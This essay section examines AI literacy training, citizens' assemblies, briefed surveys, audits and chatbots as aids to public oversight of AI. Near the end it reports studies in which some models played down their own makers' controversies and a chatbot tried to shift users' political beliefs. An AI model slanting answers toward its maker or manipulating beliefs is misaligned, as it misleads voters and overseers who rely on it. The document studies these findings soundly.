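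*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared 141 people who played the part of a language model in training with 133 people in a control group. The trained group rated their AI literacy higher, at 55.2 points against 51.4, with the biggest gain in understanding data. The groups did not differ significantly on ethics or in how well they thought they could recognise AI's attempts to persuade them. The exercise may therefore have taught people how models work without making them feel better able to resist AI persuasion. These are all self-ratings, so the gains could partly reflect confidence.

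*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) shows that the measured benefit of training can depend on the test used. Trainees on a robotics programme, some of them from the US Navy, did significantly better on quizzes after each unit, but their scores on two broader AI literacy tests did not rise significantly. They may have learned the quiz answers without being able to apply them elsewhere. However, the first group had only about 13 people, too few to rule out a moderate improvement on the broader tests.

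The format of a lesson seems to matter less than its subject. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared interactive simulations with ordinary written materials on topics such as fairness and language models. Both improved people's answers in some areas, and the more effective format varied by topic.

The most encouraging result comes from a study that measured behaviour. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle-school pupils who attended a two-hour workshop used a chatbot better in a science task than a control group, who struggled to choose good prompts and challenge poor answers. Legislators also challenge poor answers at hearings. But the researchers measured only short-term effects, and legislators may annoy a powerful company by challenging it, a risk the pupils did not face when correcting a chatbot.

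None of these studies tested whether people oversee AI better after training. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who know more about AI support regulation slightly more, but this doesn't show that training improves oversight, because people may learn about AI after they start worrying about it. The best evidence that a course can change official decisions is still Ash and colleagues' study of judges, which looked at a course on economics rather than AI.

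### Whether voluntary courses widen the gap

Voluntary courses can widen the gap in AI literacy because people who already know something about AI are more likely to hear about a course, have time for it and expect to pass.

Who enrols in a course can affect the gap in AI literacy more than how well the course is designed. Suppose a better-informed group averages 6 out of 10 on a test, a less-informed group averages 4, and a course adds two points to the score of anyone who takes it. If 20% of the better-informed group and 5% of the less-informed group take the course, the averages rise to 6.4 and 4.1, and the gap grows from 2 points to 2.3. Even if the course adds three points for less-informed people and only one for better-informed people, the gap still grows to 2.05.

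The published figures are not detailed enough to show whether training reaches the people who need it most. About 40% of people registered for Elements of AI are women, and a quarter are over 45, compared with about half of the EU's population. These figures don't include participants' education, which predicts knowledge of AI better than age does. The British government says it wants to direct support to the workers who need it most, but outsiders can't check whether it has without a breakdown of who completes the training.

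Because training under Article 4 is compulsory, it can reach a warehouse worker who would never enrol in an online course. It will miss most retired people, however, and the least skilled groups in the Dutch survey were also the oldest. Libraries, benefits offices and unions might reach older people more easily, particularly if they taught them how to question a decision about their own pension or benefit claim.

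Legislatures could have a similar divide. A member who already employs a technology adviser is more likely to send that adviser to Stanford for training, or to request a fellow, than a member whose two aides spend their days answering constituents' letters. Organisers could reserve places for offices that have never applied.

### A trial in legislative offices

Organisers could test whether training improves oversight by randomly choosing which legislative offices to offer it to. Zelizer's experiment with briefings showed that a legislature will sometimes accept random assignment. State legislatures would suit a trial better than Congress because they have many more offices and pass many more AI laws.

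Suppose 190 state legislators' offices apply for a one-day course on error rates, independent testing, companies' incentives and legal remedies. The organisers pair offices of the same party with similar committee work, and toss a coin to decide which office in each pair takes the course this year and which takes it next year. Researchers collect the questions that all 190 legislators ask at hearings and the amendments they file. Reviewers who don't know which offices have taken the course then judge whether each question asks for evidence, such as how often a system wrongly flags someone or who tested it, and whether each amendment would make a law easier to enforce.

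If 30% of untrained legislators ask at least one such question in a session, and the course raises this to 50%, a trial of about 190 offices would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise to 40% would take about 710 offices. Stanford's course is too small for either trial in a single year. With 26 offices trained and 26 waiting, researchers could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30% to 68%.

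Attendance also affects how many offices the trial needs. If the organisers drew lots among all offices instead of only applicants, and half of those invited came, a 20-point effect on those who attended would shrink to 10 points across everyone invited. The trial would then need the larger number of offices. Limiting the trial to applicants keeps it affordable, but the results might not apply to legislators who have no interest in AI.

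More questions and amendments would not prove that oversight had improved, since a legislator could file ten bad amendments. The researchers could also hold a mock hearing at which a company's witness makes five sound claims and five misleading ones, such as that fraud software is "95% accurate". Offices would score well for challenging the misleading claims and accepting the sound ones, so training that only made people suspicious of everything would not improve their scores.

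The trial could also test whether skill in using AI carries over to overseeing it. Offices in the comparison group could get a day's training in using chatbots instead of waiting a year. If they did as well at the mock hearing as offices that had studied evidence and remedies, the many programmes that teach people to use AI would be more useful for oversight than they now appear.

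## Overseeing AI when most people do not understand it

Some methods are meant to keep oversight working even if most people never learn much about AI. Organisers can pick a small group of citizens by lot and teach them, and pollsters can brief people before asking for their opinions. Auditors can test a system and report the result in plain terms, and legislators who have no time to read a bill can use a chatbot to explain it. All of these reduce how much an overseer has to know, but they still depend on experts, whom somebody has to choose and pay.

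### How a mini-public works

Members of a mini-public start with whatever they know, then study an issue, question experts and make recommendations. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), Ireland has used mini-publics to consider same-sex marriage and abortion, and Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made them a permanent part of city government.

In November 2025, the Swiss technology university EPFL held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how it chose the members. EPFL wrote to 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing to give up four days. The organisers then drew 40 members in a lottery weighted towards volunteers from underrepresented groups. Graduates made up 49% of the volunteers but only 37.5% of the assembly.

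The organisers adjusted the lottery for age, sex, education and political views, but not for knowledge of AI. EPFL suspects that the technical subject put off some people who felt unfamiliar with it. Only 2.5% of the people invited volunteered, so the assembly may still have contained too many people who were comfortable with AI. The organisers had asked people in a questionnaire how familiar they were with AI, and could have used the answers in the draw.

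On the first day, Marcel Salathé, a professor at EPFL, explained how AI works and what it takes to build it, and two Swiss parliamentarians discussed regulation. After more talks and questions on the second day, the members listed the issues that mattered most to them. They spent the second weekend choosing five issues and writing 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit whether AI meets ethical standards. The members could decide that Switzerland should have auditors without knowing how to carry out an audit, but the new body would need people who know how.

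The 39 members who completed a final questionnaire viewed AI more favourably, on average, than they had at the start. EPFL reported this change in attitudes but no change in knowledge. EPFL presents the proposals as a contribution to political debate, and no authority has to reply to them.

### A county assembly on government use of AI

Snohomish County, in Washington State, held an assembly over three weekends in spring 2026 on how the county government should use AI. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that 40 residents took part at the start, while KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) counts 29 members. The organisers paid each person $500 and provided childcare, which helped them reach people who rarely attend council meetings. Some members did not know what a large language model was, and others worked in AI.

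Members learned that the county already used AI in several ways, including licence plate cameras and a tool that suggests questions for emergency call operators to ask. Each proposal needed 80% support. The assembly approved 35 of more than 50, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. A proposal that AI should assist employees instead of replacing whole departments got 79%, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted.

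One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit of about 5%. Anyone can join this debate, because how many mistakes to accept is a question of values. But members also need to know which errors are included in the rate. The benefits office's fraud software gets 5% of all claims wrong, so it would pass the stricter test, although five in six of the people it flags are honest. A statistician could have explained this in a few minutes. The assembly also recommended an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which could work out such details.

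The county council was expected to say which proposals it would adopt and why, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council recognised the assembly's work in July. This recognition did not amount to adopting any of the proposals, though councillors told KNKX they would consider making them law.

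### Who picks the experts

People who are new to a subject struggle to notice what a speaker has left out, so whoever picks the speakers has a lot of influence. At the Swiss assembly, the organiser's own professor gave some of the main talks. Members later called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. They may well have wanted this anyway, since 57% of people who answered the original questionnaire already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Still, the recommendation would have been more convincing if members had also heard from a speaker who wanted to spend the money on something else.

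The Snohomish County executive kept its staff away from the assembly to protect the assembly's independence, so members could not question the people who used the tools. One member, Jessica Rhodes, told KNKX that facilitators had dismissed concerns about the environmental effects of data centres. The facilitators said they had to concentrate on what the county controls, but they eventually let her and a few others add their environmental proposals as an appendix.

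AI companies sometimes help to run such exercises. Stanford University has organised public forums on AI with industry partners, including Meta, and planned one on AI agents for 2026, according to Stanford FSI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly would still need to hear from people who understand the most advanced models, many of whom work for those companies. Organisers could let a company and its critics each choose half of the speakers, and let members call witnesses neither side had suggested.

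### Whether deliberation changes opinions and laws

The best evidence on opinions comes from deliberative polls, in which researchers survey people before and after they study and discuss an issue. The political scientist Sveinung Arnesen and his colleagues ran one on the use of AI in decision-making and compared participants with a control group. Participants became more supportive of using AI once they knew more about specific uses, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. The Swiss assembly's members also came to view AI more favourably. Learning may reduce exaggerated fears, but briefings that cover benefits more than failures could also make people more favourable.

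Some opinions are harder to change than others. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that only 30% of participants in discussions organised through vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, changed their view on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry.

A careful deliberation can still have little influence on the law. In October 2025, Stanford researchers held a deliberative poll on a Colorado law that regulates AI used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the US and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The same month, Colorado's governor convened a working group that met behind closed doors, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado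 AI regulations*. Business and technology groups often disagreed with civil rights and labour groups, but they eventually agreed on a new framework. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that the legislature passed a compromise in May 2026 that weakened the law and delayed it again. The working group had the governor's backing and a direct route into the legislative process, which probably mattered more than how well its members represented the public.

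Ireland has a stronger record of acting on mini-publics' recommendations. It held referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion after mini-publics proposed changing the law. An Irish parliamentary committee has now recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Surveys that brief people first

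A mini-public teaches a few dozen people for several days, while a briefed survey teaches a thousand or more for about 20 minutes. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, gave 1,202 US adults background information and arguments for and against several policies. After reading five arguments on each side, 79% favoured requiring AI that makes important decisions to pass a test before use.

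In 2026, the same researchers asked about similar policies without a briefing. They published results for one competitive congressional district in the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026):

| Policy | In favour after a briefing, whole US, 2025 | In favour without a briefing, Colorado's 8th district, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test new AI that makes important decisions | 79% | 79% |
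| Let the government audit such AI once in use | 78% | 69% |
| Label deepfakes | 80% | 88% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 88% |

The two surveys covered different places and years, and the Colorado sample had only 500 people, so the briefing may not explain the differences. But the surveys show little sign that people who had not read a briefing wanted very different policies. To measure a briefing's effect, researchers would have to give it to a random half of a single sample.

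The briefing also left a large gap between people with different levels of education. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 93% favoured testing AI before use, compared with 75% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Everyone had seen the same information, so the difference must come from something else, such as how people interpreted it or how much they trust the government to run the tests.

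Whoever writes a survey's briefing can influence the answers. The Maryland survey presented five arguments for testing AI before use and five against. The argument for testing that the largest number of people found very convincing described fraud software that wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people, some of whom lost their homes. None of the arguments against testing described a particular group that delays would hurt, such as patients waiting for a better cancer scan.

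People on opposing sides of an issue can reduce this problem by writing poll questions together. In September 2024, an economist who opposed California's AI safety bill worked on a poll with the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation. Their survey of 1,018 likely voters found 2.5 times as many supporters of the bill as opponents, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill later that month.

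### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

Citizens can decide how much risk to accept, but somebody has to find out how risky a system is. Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers can turn technical questions into ones that an overseer without technical training can answer:

| Source of information | Technical question | Question for the overseer | Who still needs expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
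| Audit | Does this software treat women unfairly? | Did it pass, and who chose the auditor? | The auditor and whoever designs the test |
| Incident report | How could this system fail? | What went wrong, how often, and has the company fixed it? | Staff who recognise and classify failures |
| Whistleblower | Is the company's claim about safety true? | Does an internal document contradict it? | The employee and an official who can check the document |

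Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to get an independent audit for bias and publish a summary. Suppose the software selects 20% of women and 30% of men. The auditor divides the first figure by the second and reports a ratio of 0.67. A city councillor can see from this that the software selects women less often without knowing how it ranks people, though the ratio doesn't show why.

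However, the law helps only if employers publish their audits. Lucas Wright, a researcher at Cornell University, and his colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide that the law does not cover their software, so the researchers could not tell how many were breaking it.

An auditor may also go easy on a company that chooses and pays her, because a harsh report could lose her the client. Economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers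 made these changes together, so they could not tell how much of the effect came from the payment alone.

A regulator could use the same method for AI by collecting fees from companies and assigning auditors at random. Rechecking would be harder than it was in Gujarat, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a chatbot is safe. A second auditor would also need access to the same model and records.

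Even an honest audit is of little use if overseers can't understand it. The head of the benefits office might receive 200 pages of statistics and remember only that the software is "95% accurate". She would learn more from one sentence on the first page saying that 495 of the 590 people the software flagged were honest. Lawmakers could require auditors to start with such a sentence and to list what the company did not let them examine.

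Incident reports are easier to read but can mislead. Suppose one company reports 40 serious failures in 10 million uses of its product, and another reports 10 in a million. The second company's failure rate is 2.5 times as high, even though it reports fewer failures. A company that looks hard for failures will also report more of them than one that doesn't look. Overseers therefore need to know how often people use a product and how the company searches for problems. Like complaints, incident reports miss harms that nobody notices, such as a job applicant's unfair rejection.

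Whistleblowers can reveal things an inspector would not know to ask for. At least four Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf knew about the simulator test in which a pilot reacted too slowly. One message from any of them to the right official might have prompted an investigation before the first crash.

Employees are more likely to speak up if the law protects them from losing their jobs, and significant majorities of Californians support such protection, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but a programmer who saw that fraud-detection software was flagging too many honest people would have to rely on other laws. The official who receives a report also needs access to an expert, because a whistleblower can misunderstand a test or hold a grudge against the company.

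### The case for chatbots as explainers

Legislators, officials and citizens can now ask a chatbot to explain a bill or a risk, which may be the easiest way to make up for what they don't know. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy’s Information Problem*, the law professor Bertrall Ross (2025) argues that chatbots could help voters hold politicians to account. Voters have little time to study policy, so they rely on shortcuts such as party labels and endorsements. Ross thinks these shortcuts have become less useful. People with less education find them harder to use, and polarisation has made party labels more a sign of which side someone belongs to than a guide to which policies would help them.

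A chatbot could instead tell a voter how a bill would affect someone in her situation. Ross adds that not everyone would have to use it. If journalists and rival candidates could easily find out when a politician had voted against his constituents' interests, the politician might behave differently even if few voters checked for themselves.

People already use chatbots for much of this kind of work. Seeking information, writing and handling documents accounted for 89.5% of users' messages in political conversations, according to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Many of these conversations were about dealing with public institutions. A claimant who asks a chatbot to explain a letter from the benefits office might learn that she can appeal.

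Ross's argument depends on governments first making sure chatbots are trustworthy, by regulating the quality of their data and requiring transparency. For AI policy, this is partly circular, because voters would need good oversight of AI before they could rely on AI to help them oversee it. Regulators could start with a simple check, such as whether chatbots give the right deadline for an appeal.

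### Errors, unequal benefits and company bias

Checks like this are needed because chatbots make mistakes. In a 2025 study led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists checked about 3,000 answers to questions about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Chatbots have improved since then, but an overseer who uses one because she lacks knowledge will find its remaining mistakes harder to spot.

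Skilled users may also benefit more. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a trial of a chatbot that helps people decide how to vote. Compared with people who rarely or never used chatbots, daily users had about 2.4 times the odds of reporting a larger gain in political knowledge. But people who were less confident about politics tended to report larger gains than the most confident, so such a tool could widen the gap between frequent and infrequent chatbot users while narrowing the gap in political confidence. Participants rated their own gains, and those who like chatbots may be more inclined to say they learned from one.

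*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measured political knowledge before and after people discussed an issue with a chatbot. How much people engaged and how capable they felt of understanding politics mattered more than the explanations the chatbot gave. People who doubt they can understand politics may therefore gain little from a better explanation.

The third worry is that overseers will learn about AI companies from those companies' own products. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. Some, but not all, models played down their own makers' controversies. The researchers could not say whether the companies had intended this.

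*Value Leakage* (2026) found no such favouritism when it asked some leading models how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Naming OpenAI in the prompt did not change the estimates of two OpenAI models, and the estimate from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 4% lower when the prompt named Google. A forecast about technology is a weaker test of company bias than a question about a scandal, so both findings could be right.

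A legislator would be unlikely to notice such a bias herself. Suppose a chatbot leaves out an important criticism in 30% of answers about its maker and 20% of answers about other companies. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, she would need to ask roughly 290 questions about the maker and 290 about other companies. A testing body could easily do this and publish the result. In the meantime, she could also ask a rival company's chatbot, though this would not help with criticisms that both companies would rather avoid.

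A short warning may help people resist deliberate persuasion. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants who read a general warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their beliefs gained some protection. A warning is much easier to provide than a course, but it should not also make people dismiss accurate explanations.

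Organisers of mini-publics might also use AI to run discussions among many more people. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped run it, and expected its quality to be lower. People who saw fewer benefits in AI were the most reluctant. An assembly on AI that used AI to run its discussions could lose many of the sceptics it needs to hear from. The Swiss assembly deliberated without AI.
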